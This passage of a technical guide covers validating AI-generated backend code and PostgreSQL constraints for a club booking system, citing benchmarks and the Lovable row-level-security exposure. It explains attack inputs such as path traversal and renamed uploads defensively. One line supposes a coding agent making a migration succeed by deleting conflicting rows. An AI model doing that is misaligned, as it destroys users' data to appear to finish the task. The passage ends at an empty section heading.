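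That case also shows that strict validation can break a working client over a harmless extra field. Without `extra="forbid"`, Pydantic silently drops unknown fields. That would also protect the club from a forged `member_id`, as long as the handler uses only the checked model, but it would hide mistakes. If the page sent `notes` instead of `note`, the booking would succeed and the caretaker would never see the message. For a new application whose developer controls both the page and the API, rejection is probably the better default.

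### What the framework does and does not check

FastAPI and similar typed frameworks do a lot of input checking from short type declarations alone. FastAPI checks that the body is valid JSON, that the required fields are present and that each value fits its type. It also converts some values, so the text `"6"` becomes the number 6 unless the developer asks for strict types.

Ranges, lengths and permitted values are enforced only if someone declares them. A field declared only as `attendees: int` accepts 0 and −3. It also accepts three billion, which is too large for PostgreSQL's `integer` type and would cause a server error on insertion.

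A rule that compares two fields needs a function such as `end_after_start`. Checking the room's existence and capacity requires a database query, so the handler does it. The handler does not check for overlapping bookings or enforce the limit of five. Checking either there would be open to the same race condition as the search for duplicate emails.

The framework also doesn't check a request's fields if the endpoint doesn't use a model. The weak handler also uses FastAPI, but it declares the request as a plain `dict`, which accepts any JSON object. A developer who reads that FastAPI validates requests automatically could easily miss this.

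### How generated validation goes wrong

An assistant can write code that looks like the corrected version but still lets bad input through. The simplest fault is a check that runs only in the browser, like the one Claude wrote for blank comments in the Supabase example. Nobody notices the fault while using the page, because the page works as expected. It appears when someone sends a bad request straight to the API with a command-line tool such as `curl` and the server accepts it.

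Another fault is checking a value's type but not its size. Farinha searched 28 FastAPI backends that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from prompts with no security instructions, and found no limit on field length in any of them. In a separate set of 59 short Python tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 included type validation in 20 files, defensive limits in 5 and lists of permitted inputs in 3. These counts come from text searches, and not every task needs such limits.

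One of those tasks was to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number and handles negative numbers, non-integers and infinite loops. Claude's code checked the type and the sign but set no upper bound. When a test called the function with *n* = 10¹⁵, it ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds. On a web server, a request like that could tie up a worker process that other users need. Testing with zero, a negative number, a huge number and very long text will expose most faults of this kind.

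A file's name is weak evidence of its content, so checking the name alone doesn't reliably keep out bad uploads. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, on 81 Python prompts. In the upload tasks, the generated code only checked the file extension and, in some cases, cleaned up the file name.

If the club let members attach a PDF programme to a booking, a member could rename any file to `programme.pdf` and pass such a check. Some of the generated code for storing PDFs was weaker still, because it only looked for the expected extension somewhere in the name, so a file called `programme.pdf.html` could get through. If the club's site displayed that file, a script inside it could run in other members' browsers. A developer can test for this fault by uploading a web page renamed in this way. A safer design inspects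 the file's structure, renames the file and stores it where the server will not run it. Morkonda and colleagues found no code that isolated uploads in a restricted directory.

File names are also input, and the tools differed in how well they checked them. For a page that displays an image chosen by name, Gemini's code returned an error if the name was missing but otherwise opened whatever path it received. A request for `../../etc/passwd` could read a system file. IBM's watsonx used a function from Flask, another Python framework, that restricts requests to one folder.

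Morkonda and colleagues recorded 130 upload flaws and 66 cases in which a path could lead outside its folder, but only 4 under the label "improper input validation". That last figure understates the validation failures, because only 5 of the 81 prompts targeted that label, and most of the upload and path flaws are validation failures with a more specific name. The counts are rough, because GPT-4o identified the upload flaws and a static analyser identified the path flaws, without any attacks on running code. The models are also several generations old, so the kinds of mistake are more useful than their frequency.

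### When the code ignores its own validation

The hardest fault to see is a correct check whose result the program does not use. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova, in *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, their slides for the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, give a good example from an online shop. They wrote the code themselves as training material, so it shows how the fault works but not how often assistants produce it. A shortened version looks like this:

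```python
def usable_codes(codes):
    return {code for code in codes if is_valid_and_unused(code)}

def apply_discounts(order, codes, usable):
    for code in codes:          # the customer's original list
        if code in usable:
            discount(order, code)
```

A customer submits three coupon codes: `SAVE50`, `30OFF` and `SAVE50` again. The first function returns a set, which cannot contain duplicates, so the result is `SAVE50` and `30OFF`. The second function goes through the original list and checks only whether each code is in the set. Both copies of `SAVE50` pass, so the function takes off 50% twice.

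Each function looks reasonable by itself, and a reviewer might approve both. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova built 33 examples in which parts of a program disagree about the same data, and report that static analysers' built-in rules failed to find such bugs. For the coupons, they suggest assigning the validator's result to the name that held the input, as in `codes = usable_codes(codes)`, so that later code that uses `codes` gets the checked version.

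In another example, a request contains two values for a tip, 20 in the web address and −50 in the body. The validation code reads the address first and accepts the 20. The checkout code uses the −50 from the body, so the customer receives $50.

The booking endpoint would have the same weakness if the handler declared `booking: BookingRequest` but inserted the raw request body. Ordinary bookings would still work. A developer can find the fault by sending a value that validation should change, such as a note with spaces around it, and checking what the database stored.

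The Turku thesis also found operations in an insecure order, which can defeat a check even when its logic is right. For example, if an upload handler saves a file before examining it, rejection comes too late. Scanners that read the source code mainly found configuration problems in the generated backends, while manual attacks found the ordering and mass assignment faults. DeepSeek V3.2's code built successfully more often than the other models' code but was the most vulnerable, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with syntax and produced safer, less functional code. Five tasks provide only weak evidence for ranking the models, but the results are a good reason not to assume that working code validates its input properly.

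### How complete backends perform in BaxBench

In February 2025, Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues published *BaxBench*, which measures how often models write backends that work and withstand attack. Its 392 tasks cover 28 scenarios, such as a service for registration and login, each to be written in 14 frameworks across six programming languages.

Each task comes with an API specification, a formal description of the endpoints and their inputs and outputs. The model therefore starts with a list of fields, unlike an assistant that receives only the club's one-sentence request. The benchmark runs the application in isolation and performs functional tests on it. It then tries exploits through the same API, such as submitting a file path that leads outside the permitted folder or text that alters a database query. A solution counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and no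 exploit succeeds.

In the original results, even the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for only 60% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs.

Later models do much better. The figures below come from *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) and from Farinha, and all are for prompts without security instructions.

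| Model | Tasks | Working | Working and secure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks | 81% | 60% | von Arx and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 scenarios in FastAPI | 93% | 61% | Farinha |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28 scenarios in FastAPI | 82% | 57% | Farinha |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28 scenarios in Flask | 86% | 64% | Farinha |

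Small differences between these rows mean little. Farinha generated each solution once, so a single scenario changes a score by 3.6 percentage points, and the benchmark's published result for Opus 4.5 is slightly lower, at 56.1%. Von Arx and colleagues also left out exploits that exhaust the server's resources, because they found that many of them penalized code unfairly. None of these models is current. Claude Sonnet 5.5's higher score on the 48 tasks described earlier suggests that newer models would do better, but those tasks are not part of BaxBench.

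BaxBench's original exploits may also make the code look safer than it is. Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5 writes new tests and exploits. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a repaired one. When they ran the new exploits on existing BaxBench solutions, more than twice as many proved insecure as with the original exploits. They checked all 71 new exploits by hand and judged only one unsound.

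They then used the system to create 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working code for 83% of these tasks but working and secure code for only 36%, so more than half of its working applications had an exploitable flaw. It produced working and secure code for 25% of the ten hardest scenarios, which have about five endpoints each, and for only 36% of the ten easiest, which have one. The system was instructed to choose applications that would be easy to attack if built carelessly, which probably accounts for part of the drop from 60%. A booking API has a less obvious attack surface than many of these applications, but it would also have more than one endpoint.

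BaxBench's exploits cover 13 types of weakness, not just poor validation, and each scenario tests for only a few of them. A backend can score well while accepting a booking that ends before it starts, because no exploit tests for that. For input validation, Wu and colleagues found a much lower rate of working and secure code on their harder benchmark, about 15%.

Vero and colleagues found that models had more trouble writing correct and secure applications in less popular frameworks, which favours a widely used one for the club, such as FastAPI or Flask. Those two performed similarly in Farinha's results, even though FastAPI has built-in request validation and Flask does not. However, each had only 28 attempts, so a modest difference could easily have been missed, and many of the exploits test things that a typed request model does not address. The advantage of FastAPI's models is that they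 put an endpoint's rules in one place, where a developer can compare them with the list of fields.

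## Getting constraints and access rules into the database schema

`BookingRequest` checks only the data that arrives at one endpoint. Its rules don't apply if a later endpoint changes a booking or if somebody corrects a row directly in the database. The schema below applies the first five protections on the club's list, and the limits on layouts and notes, whatever route the data takes.

```sql
CREATE EXTENSION IF NOT EXISTS btree_gist;

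CREATE TABLE members (
    id     integer GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    name   text NOT NULL,
    email  text NOT NULL
);
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_account_per_email ON members (lower(email));

CREATE TABLE rooms (
    id        integer GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    name      text NOT NULL UNIQUE,
    capacity  integer NOT NULL CHECK (capacity >= 1)
);

CREATE TABLE bookings (
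    id         integer GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    member_id  integer NOT NULL REFERENCES members (id) ON DELETE RESTRICT,
    room_id    integer NOT NULL REFERENCES rooms (id) ON DELETE RESTRICT,
    starts_at  timestamptz NOT NULL,
    ends_at    timestamptz NOT NULL,
    attendees  integer NOT NULL CHECK (attendees >= 1),
    layout     text NOT NULL CHECK (layout IN ('theatre', 'tables')),
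    note       text NOT NULL DEFAULT '' CHECK (char_length(note) <= 300),
    CONSTRAINT ends_after_start CHECK (ends_at > starts_at),
    CONSTRAINT no_overlap EXCLUDE USING gist (
        room_id WITH =,
        tstzrange(starts_at, ends_at) WITH &&
    )
);
CREATE INDEX ON bookings (member_id);
```

Suppose that member 5 has booked room 3 from 14:00 to 15:00 on 12 December, and that somebody has signed up as `ana@example.com`. PostgreSQL then refuses each of these writes:

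| Write | Rule that refuses it |
|---|---|
| Add a booking with no end time | `NOT NULL` on `ends_at` |
| Add a second room with the same name as room 3 | `UNIQUE` on `rooms.name` |
| Add a member with the email `Ana@example.com` | The unique index on `lower(email)` |
| Add a booking for room 99 | The foreign key on `room_id` |
| Delete room 3 | `ON DELETE RESTRICT` on the same foreign key |
| Add a booking from 15:00 to 14:00 | `ends_after_start` |
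| Add a booking of room 3 from 14:30 to 15:30 | `no_overlap` |

The email rule uses a unique index because a PostgreSQL `UNIQUE` constraint treats `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com` as different values and accepts only column names, not expressions such as `lower(email)`.

Each refusal reaches the API as an error. The `create_booking` handler does not catch these errors yet, so a member who asks for an occupied room would see a 500. With psycopg, a library that connects Python to PostgreSQL, the end of the handler could become:

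```python
    try:
        booking_id = insert_booking(row)
    except psycopg.errors.ExclusionViolation:
        raise HTTPException(409, "Somebody has already booked that room")
    return {"id": booking_id}
```

Status 409 means that the request conflicts with existing data.

### How the overlap rule works

An exclusion constraint forbids any two rows that satisfy all of its comparisons. `no_overlap` makes two comparisons: the rooms are the same (`=`) and the periods overlap (`&&`). Two periods overlap when each starts before the other ends:

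A starts before B ends, and B starts before A ends

A booking from 14:30 to 15:30 overlaps one from 14:00 to 15:00 because each starts before the other ends, but a booking from 15:00 to 16:00 doesn't overlap the 14:00 booking because it starts exactly when that one ends. By default, `tstzrange` includes the start of a period and excludes the end, so the club can take back-to-back bookings for a room.

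The constraint also prevents the race condition that a search in the handler allows. Kalumin and Deshpande describe exclusion constraints as a generalisation of uniqueness, in which one index is used both to search for conflicts and to lock. Two simultaneous requests for overlapping times therefore cannot both succeed, just as two sign-ups cannot share an email under `UNIQUE`. The constraint can compare only rows of one table, so the capacity rule needs another method, as does the limit of five bookings.

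Two details are easy to miss. PostgreSQL's GiST indexes can't compare integers for equality without the `btree_gist` extension, so the table definition fails with an error if the first line is missing. If the application marks bookings as cancelled instead of deleting them, the definition runs without an error, but a cancelled booking keeps blocking the room until the developer adds a condition such as `WHERE (NOT cancelled)` to the constraint.

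### What happens when a room or member is deleted

A foreign key also needs a rule for the deletion of the row it points to. If an administrator tries to delete room 3 while it has bookings, the three common choices have very different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| `RESTRICT` | The deletion fails |
| `CASCADE` | PostgreSQL deletes the room and all its bookings, past and future |
| `SET NULL` | The bookings remain but no longer name a room (in this schema the deletion fails, because `room_id` is `NOT NULL`) |

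A foreign key with no deletion rule also blocks the deletion. `RESTRICT` is a sensible starting point because an administrator can deal with the bookings and try again, whereas undoing a cascade requires a backup. The club might prefer `CASCADE` for members who leave, if it wants to free the rooms they booked and doesn't need a record of past bookings. Cascades suit rows that have no use without their parent row, such as the lines of an order.

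Assistants may choose a deletion rule without pointing it out. Fritchey (2026), in *I let Copilot build my database. Here's what I learned*, had Microsoft's Copilot design a PostgreSQL schema for an application that translates terms between SQL dialects. Copilot first drafted the SQL in a chat, along with a prompt asking for "sensible indexes, constraints, and comments", and then generated the real file in the code editor.

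The file had primary keys, required columns, foreign keys, unique constraints and a `CHECK` that kept a confidence score between 0 and 100, but it was weaker than the draft in several ways. It used `ON DELETE CASCADE` for translations, so deleting a dialect would delete every translation into it, whereas the draft used `ON DELETE RESTRICT` for its links to the table of dialects. The file also made a translation's metadata optional, which the draft had required. Its unique constraint on terms was case-sensitive, although the draft compared terms in lower case.

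(The draft had its own fault, since it put `lower(input_term)` inside a `UNIQUE` constraint, which PostgreSQL does not accept.)

Fritchey then asked Copilot to review the schema against the project's acceptance criteria. It raised eight issues, including the case-sensitive constraint, but did not mention the deletion rule or that the confidence score could be null, which passes the `CHECK`. Fritchey, a database specialist with about thirty years' experience, accepted six of the suggestions and found this second pass the most useful technique in the experiment. One person's account can't show how often a deletion rule changes between drafts, but the word after `ON DELETE` is worth checking because the check is quick and a mistake can be serious.

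PostgreSQL does not index a foreign key's column automatically. Without the index on the schema's last line, deleting a member would be slower because PostgreSQL would have to search the whole `bookings` table. Kanu, in *Vibe coding and databases*, reports that assistants regularly create the foreign key but omit the index. When Fritchey used Copilot, it indexed nearly every column, which slows down writes. Neither mistake would have a noticeable effect for a club with forty members.

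### Adding a constraint to a table that already has data

Developers often add constraints late, after bad rows have accumulated. PostgreSQL checks the existing rows when it adds a constraint and refuses to add it if any row breaks the rule. The first step is therefore a query that finds those rows. This one lists every pair of overlapping bookings:

```sql
SELECT a.id, b.id
FROM bookings a
JOIN bookings b ON a.room_id = b.room_id AND a.id < b.id
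WHERE a.starts_at < b.ends_at AND b.starts_at < a.ends_at;
```

Somebody then has to decide which booking in each pair to keep, since neither the database nor an assistant can supply the answer. A coding agent told only to make the change succeed could do so by deleting rows, so the developer should settle this before the agent changes any data.

For a `CHECK` or a foreign key, the developer can protect new data immediately and clean up later:

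```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD CONSTRAINT ends_after_start
    CHECK (ends_at > starts_at) NOT VALID;

-- after correcting the old rows
ALTER TABLE bookings VALIDATE CONSTRAINT ends_after_start;
```

`NOT VALID` skips the check of existing rows but applies the rule to every later insert and update. If an old booking ends before it starts, PostgreSQL will therefore reject any update to that row that does not fix the times, even one that only corrects a note. `UNIQUE` and exclusion constraints do not support `NOT VALID` because they depend on an index that cannot contain conflicting rows. The club must resolve duplicate emails and overlapping bookings before adding these constraints.

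### Which rules to leave in application code

A rule belongs in the schema if it must always hold and PostgreSQL can check it from the data it covers. Everything in the schema above meets both conditions. The API can repeat some of the same rules to give better error messages, as `BookingRequest` does, but developers then have to update those rules in both places. If the club buys a projector and adds a `cinema` layout, a developer who updates only the request model will get errors from the database.

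Some simple-looking rules don't fit in a constraint. For example, a ban on bookings in the past depends on the current time. PostgreSQL would accept `CHECK (starts_at > now())`, but check constraints are meant for conditions that an unchanged row will always pass once it has passed. A valid booking would violate this one as soon as it began. Editing last week's booking would then fail, and so would restoring the table from a backup. The API is a better place for this rule because it applies to the request rather than the stored row.

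Copilot also had to make this choice in Fritchey's project. Its draft required two named entries in each translation's metadata and left that rule to "application logic, not DB constraints". No application existed yet, so nothing would enforce the rule until someone wrote that code. The later review suggested enforcing it in the application or with a `CHECK` constraint.

### How well models design schemas

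Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' designs match existing schemas in *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* Their benchmark, SchemaBridge, contains 902 schemas from three collections, and 757 of these come with written requirements. Five models wrote schemas from those requirements. The two strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, are well behind the best current models, and the other three are much smaller open models.

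The benchmark reports an F1 score for each part of a schema. Suppose the reference schema has ten foreign keys and a model writes eight, six of which match. Precision is the share of the model's foreign keys that match (6 ÷ 8 = 0.75), and recall is the share of the reference's foreign keys that the model found (6 ÷ 10 = 0.60). F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67

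A model therefore loses points both for leaving out a foreign key and for adding one that the reference lacks. The table shows how the two strongest models scored when working from written requirements. RSchema has 518 mostly small schemas, averaging 4.7 tables each, and SchemaBench has 239 larger ones from software projects.

| Part of the schema | Claude Sonnet 4.6, RSchema | GPT-5.4-mini, RSchema | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SchemaBench | GPT-5.4-mini, SchemaBench |
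|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Columns | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Data types and nullability | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Primary keys and `UNIQUE` | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Foreign keys | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

No model scored above 0.27 on foreign keys, but this score can understate how many links between tables the models included. A foreign key counts only if both tables and both columns have the same names as in the reference, ignoring case and punctuation. If a model wrote the club's schema perfectly but called the bookings table `reservations`, its foreign keys would score zero.

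The table scores suggest that differences in naming and design matter a lot. If about half of the tables match, and matches are independent, both tables in a pair match only about a quarter of the time. The foreign-key score could therefore be near 0.26 even if the models linked their own tables sensibly. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching may count valid alternatives as errors. They attribute the low scores largely to descriptions that name the main entities but leave types, nullability and relationships implicit.

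Another experiment gave models the missing detail. GPT-5.4-mini received the SQL of an existing schema and described it in ordinary English, either in one short paragraph or in an exhaustive one that covered every column, key and relationship. GPT-4o-mini then rebuilt the schema from the description alone. These are the scores for SchemaBench:

| Part of the schema | Short description | Exhaustive description |
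|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.741 | 0.958 |
| Columns | 0.251 | 0.923 |
| Data types and nullability | 0.173 | 0.737 |
| Primary keys and `UNIQUE` | 0.291 | 0.942 |
| Foreign keys | 0.228 | 0.909 |

The model that wrote the description could see the finished schema, so the description already contained the answers, including the names. The rise from 0.228 to 0.909 therefore shows that even a weak model can turn a complete specification into SQL fairly accurately. It doesn't measure the benefit of a better prompt. A developer who starts with an idea for a booking site would first have to work out that specification, which is most of the job.

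Types and nullability remained the weakest part. On RSchema, the exhaustive description did not improve them (0.360 against 0.351), although Chakrabarti and colleagues suspect that the dataset's conventions are partly responsible. Since `NOT NULL` determines whether several other constraints work, it is worth checking separately in any generated schema.

Good names help a model infer missing foreign keys. When the researchers hid the foreign keys in otherwise complete schemas, GPT-4o-mini restored 68.7% of them where the rest of the schema contained a clue, such as a naming pattern, and 28.8% where it didn't. This suggests that an assistant is likely to link a `room_id` column to a `rooms` table.

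SchemaBridge does not score `CHECK` constraints or deletion rules, and none of its five categories covers exclusion constraints, so it leaves out much of what protects the club's data. A schema that let a booking end before it began could still get full marks.

The reference schemas are also a modest standard. Only 15.9% of those in the enterprise collection and 11.3% of those in SchemaBench declare any `UNIQUE` constraint apart from primary keys. (None in RSchema do, but its reference format records only tables, columns, primary keys and foreign keys.) An assistant that makes the club's emails unique is therefore adding a kind of constraint that most of these human designs lack entirely. SchemaBridge would penalise the assistant for adding it if the reference lacked it. Some of the schemas come from public benchmarks and data repositories, so they may have fewer constraints than the applications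 behind them. Still, the low figures are consistent with the evidence that developers often left constraints out before AI wrote code.

### A stricter test of data integrity

Human judges can accept a valid alternative that a matching program would reject. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling*, Félix, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 to design databases for a hospital that tracks who enters its buildings. The requirements came in three versions of increasing complexity and avoided technical terms, as a client's description might. Each model received each version in three styles of prompt, which produced 18 designs in total.

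The evaluators used a 26-item checklist and four quality levels. The third level, "Structural Robustness and Data Integrity", required consistent keys and compulsory fields, as well as relationships that matched the hospital's rules. No design reached it, and some did not reach even the first level because they omitted essential entities or relationships.

One of GPT-5.1's schemas had plenty of foreign keys but still allowed contradictory data. It linked each visit to both a hospital and a department, although every department already belonged to a hospital. A visit could therefore be linked to hospital A and a department of hospital B without violating either foreign key. The club would have the same problem if it used several buildings and stored both a building and a room with each booking. The simplest fix is to store only the room.

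Qwen-3's designs tended to be incomplete. One merged physicians and nurses into a single employee table, so the schema lost the separate professional credentials each group needed. With two of the prompt styles, its designs scored 87% and 100% for clarity but satisfied none of the completeness items.

The study is small and covers only one setting, which is considerably more complicated than a club's bookings. Both models are now old. The differences between models and prompts were not statistically significant, so the ranking means little. The failure of all 18 designs is more informative, but the task was hard and the standard for passing was high, so the result does not predict how an assistant would handle three tables.

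### Letting members cancel only their own bookings

None of the constraints so far can tell who is making a request. The API can enforce the rule on cancellations itself by deleting a booking only where both the booking's number and the member's ID match. That works for one endpoint, and each new endpoint needs the same condition. Row-level security puts the condition in the database:

```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
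GRANT SELECT, INSERT, DELETE ON bookings TO club_api;

CREATE POLICY see_bookings ON bookings FOR SELECT TO club_api
    USING (true);

CREATE POLICY book_for_self ON bookings FOR INSERT TO club_api
    WITH CHECK (member_id = current_setting('app.member_id')::integer);

CREATE POLICY cancel_own ON bookings FOR DELETE TO club_api
    USING (member_id = current_setting('app.member_id')::integer);
```

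At the start of each transaction, the API records the logged-in member:

```sql
SELECT set_config('app.member_id', '12', true);
```

Suppose booking 17 belongs to member 5 and member 12 tries to cancel it. PostgreSQL applies the `cancel_own` condition as if it were part of the `DELETE`, finds no row that qualifies, and reports that it deleted nothing, without raising an error. The API has to check the number of deleted rows, or it will report to member 12 that the cancellation succeeded. If member 12 tries to insert a booking under member 5's ID, PostgreSQL does raise an error, because `WITH CHECK` tests the new row.

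Once row-level security is on, PostgreSQL blocks any operation that has no policy. The club's API cannot update bookings until someone writes an update policy and grants the update privilege. If a developer forgets to set `app.member_id`, inserts and deletions fail instead of going through unchecked.

The most deceptive mistake is connecting the API with the account that created `bookings`. PostgreSQL does not apply these policies to superusers or, by default, to a table's owner, so the API can delete any booking even though the policies are present and correct. The example avoids this by using a separate account, `club_api`.

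For the club, row-level security is a second barrier behind the API. In some applications it is the only one.

### Access rules in deployed applications

Many applications built with Lovable have no API of their own. The browser sends queries straight to a hosted database, often Supabase, with a key that any visitor can find. Supabase intends that key to be public, so exposing it is harmless if the row-level security policies are right. If a table lacks this protection, anyone can change the query and read every row.

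In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes how this happened in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. In March 2025, a modified query returned the site's whole `users` table, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer, who worked for the competing platform Replit, then tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. A script opened each homepage, collected its requests to outside services and modified each one to request all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

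The true percentage could be higher or lower. The script looked only at homepages and never logged in, so it missed any table that appeared elsewhere. But a few of the published examples are functions that return keys, not tables, so not all of the 303 are strictly failures of row-level security. Projects in a showcase may also differ from other projects.

Palmer tested Linkable again in May. The case in the original report had been fixed, and row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in users, but removing the login header from a request bypassed it. Palmer could still read the data and also inserted a record with its payment status set to "paid", which got around the site's payment system.

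By then Lovable had added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had a policy, so a policy of `USING (true)` would pass. In the club's schema, that expression is deliberate for viewing bookings, because members need to see which times are free, but on a payments table it would make every row public.

In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) adds two warnings that apply to AI-written schemas. Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables created in its visual editor but not for tables created with SQL, which is how an assistant usually creates them. Row-level security also applies to whole rows, so if the club's page queried the database directly, the policy that lets members see which times are free would also let them see each other's notes to the caretaker. The notes would need a separate table or restrictions on the column.

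NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an insufficient policy that let attackers read or write tables without logging in. It is marked as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Palmer argues that a platform for people without security knowledge should have safe defaults. That seems right as a matter of design, but a developer who relied on Lovable for protection in 2025 was relying on a company that did not accept that job.

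Defaults have improved since, but Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that incorrect or incomplete row-level security remains the most common vulnerability in the company's scans of projects made with AI builders. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) gives rates for a wider set of platforms, including Lovable, Bolt.new and Replit. The headline figure of 98% means little, because about half of the findings were low-severity or purely informational. The share of applications with at least one critical vulnerability, 16%, is more useful. Both are security companies and have an interest in alarming results.

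| Source | Applications | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer | 1,645 from Lovable's showcase | Modified requests from homepages, without logging in | 10.3% had inadequately protected endpoints |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 that use Supabase | Scan of live sites | 16% had a critical vulnerability of any kind |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 at least 90% written by Claude Code or Lovable | Audit by AI agents, confirmed by hand | 64% had broken access control |

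These figures do not show a trend, because the studies looked for different things in different samples. The much higher figure from Deng and colleagues is probably due in large part to their deeper search. A script that never logs in cannot find cases where one logged-in user can reach another's data. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities Deng and colleagues found. Small projects are also at risk. The smallest applications in the study averaged fewer vulnerabilities than the largest (2.13 against 12.38) but had more per thousand lines of code.

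Ownership checks may be a particular weak point when a model writes access policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested rules in Rego, a policy language, so its results may not fully apply to PostgreSQL. When prompted directly, the model produced fully correct policies for fewer than one in six of 372 inputs, mainly because it often produced no policy for a valid requirement. Among 77 cases in which it did write one, about 91% of the policies had the necessary check on the user's role. Five policies needed an ownership condition, and only two had it. A pipeline that split the task into steps included the condition in all five. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the missing condition is the one that stops members from cancelling each other's bookings.

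## Rules that a single table cannot enforce

The schema still lacks two of the club's rules: a booking's attendees must fit in the room, and a member may have at most five upcoming bookings. Since 1992 the SQL standard has included `CREATE ASSERTION`, a statement for rules that span several rows or tables, but PostgreSQL does not support it. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that does, Oracle 26ai, and its version has significant limitations.

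A developer can try to get around the limits on `CHECK` by putting a query inside a function and calling that function from the constraint. PostgreSQL accepts this, and in a simple test it rejects a booking for 25 people in a room for 20. But it checks the constraint only when a booking is inserted or updated. If an administrator later lowers the room's capacity to 10, an existing booking for 18 stays in the table. The PostgreSQL manual warns that such a constraint can also make a backup impossible to restore, even when all the data is consistent, because the rows may load in the wrong order.

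### Storing the capacity with each booking

The capacity rule does fit into ordinary constraints if each booking holds a copy of its room's capacity. These statements assume that `bookings` is still empty:

```sql
ALTER TABLE rooms ADD UNIQUE (id, capacity);

ALTER TABLE bookings
    ADD COLUMN room_capacity integer NOT NULL,
    ADD FOREIGN KEY (room_id, room_capacity)
        REFERENCES rooms (id, capacity) ON UPDATE CASCADE,
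    ADD CHECK (attendees <= room_capacity);
```

The new foreign key covers a pair of columns, so a booking's room and capacity must match the same row of `rooms`. Suppose room 3 holds 20 people. A booking for 25 fails the `CHECK`, and a booking that gives the room's capacity as 50 fails the foreign key. If an administrator lowers the capacity to 10, `ON UPDATE CASCADE` copies the new number into every booking of the room. An existing booking for 18 then fails the `CHECK`, and PostgreSQL cancels the administrator's change. The API's handler already looks up the room, so it only has to add `room.capacity` to the row it inserts.

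These constraints also hold when a booking and a capacity change overlap. Ports and Grittner explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) that a database can enforce a declared constraint at any transaction isolation level.

However, this method also applies the rule to past bookings. A booking for 18 people in room 3 last year would stop the club from recording that the room now holds 10. The club would have to delete old bookings, move them to another table, or enforce the rule with one of the methods below.

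### Two requests for a fifth booking

The limit of five is harder, because no PostgreSQL constraint counts rows. The obvious approach is for the API to count the member's upcoming bookings and insert the new one only if there are fewer than five. Suppose that member 12 has four upcoming bookings and sends two requests at once, perhaps from two browser tabs:

| Step | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
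| 1 | Counts member 12's upcoming bookings and finds 4 | |
| 2 | | Counts member 12's upcoming bookings and finds 4 |
| 3 | Inserts a booking of room 1 | |
| 4 | | Inserts a booking of room 2 |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

Member 12 now has six bookings. This race resembles the one between two sign-ups with the same email address, but a unique index cannot prevent it because the two new bookings don't share a value that must be unique. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, warns that people can deliberately exploit races like this one to attack an application. A member who wants a sixth booking only has to send two requests at the same time.

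Putting each request's count and insert inside a transaction does not help by itself. The result depends on the isolation level, which determines how far concurrent transactions can affect each other. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes three distinct levels:

| Isolation level | What a query sees | Result for the two requests |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed (the default) | Data committed before that query began | Both succeed |
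| Repeatable Read | Data committed before the transaction's first query began | Both succeed |
| Serializable | The same as Repeatable Read, but PostgreSQL also monitors what each transaction reads and writes | One succeeds and the other fails with an error |

A transaction also sees its own changes at every level.

Repeatable Read stops two transactions from changing the same row, but it doesn't stop requests A and B, because they insert different rows. This fault is called write skew. Two transactions read the same data, each writes something different based on what it read, and together they break a rule that each would have kept if it had run alone. Ports and Grittner illustrate it with two doctors on call. Each doctor's transaction checks that at least two doctors are on call and then takes that doctor off, so nobody is left on call.

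*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives an example even closer to the club's. The tasks in a job may not exceed eight hours in total. Two transactions each find seven hours of tasks and each add a one-hour task, so the total becomes nine. The paper classes this as a phantom, a related fault in which new rows match a search that another transaction has already run. Kalumin and Deshpande use "write skew" for both faults, and the remedies are the same.

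### Locking the member's row

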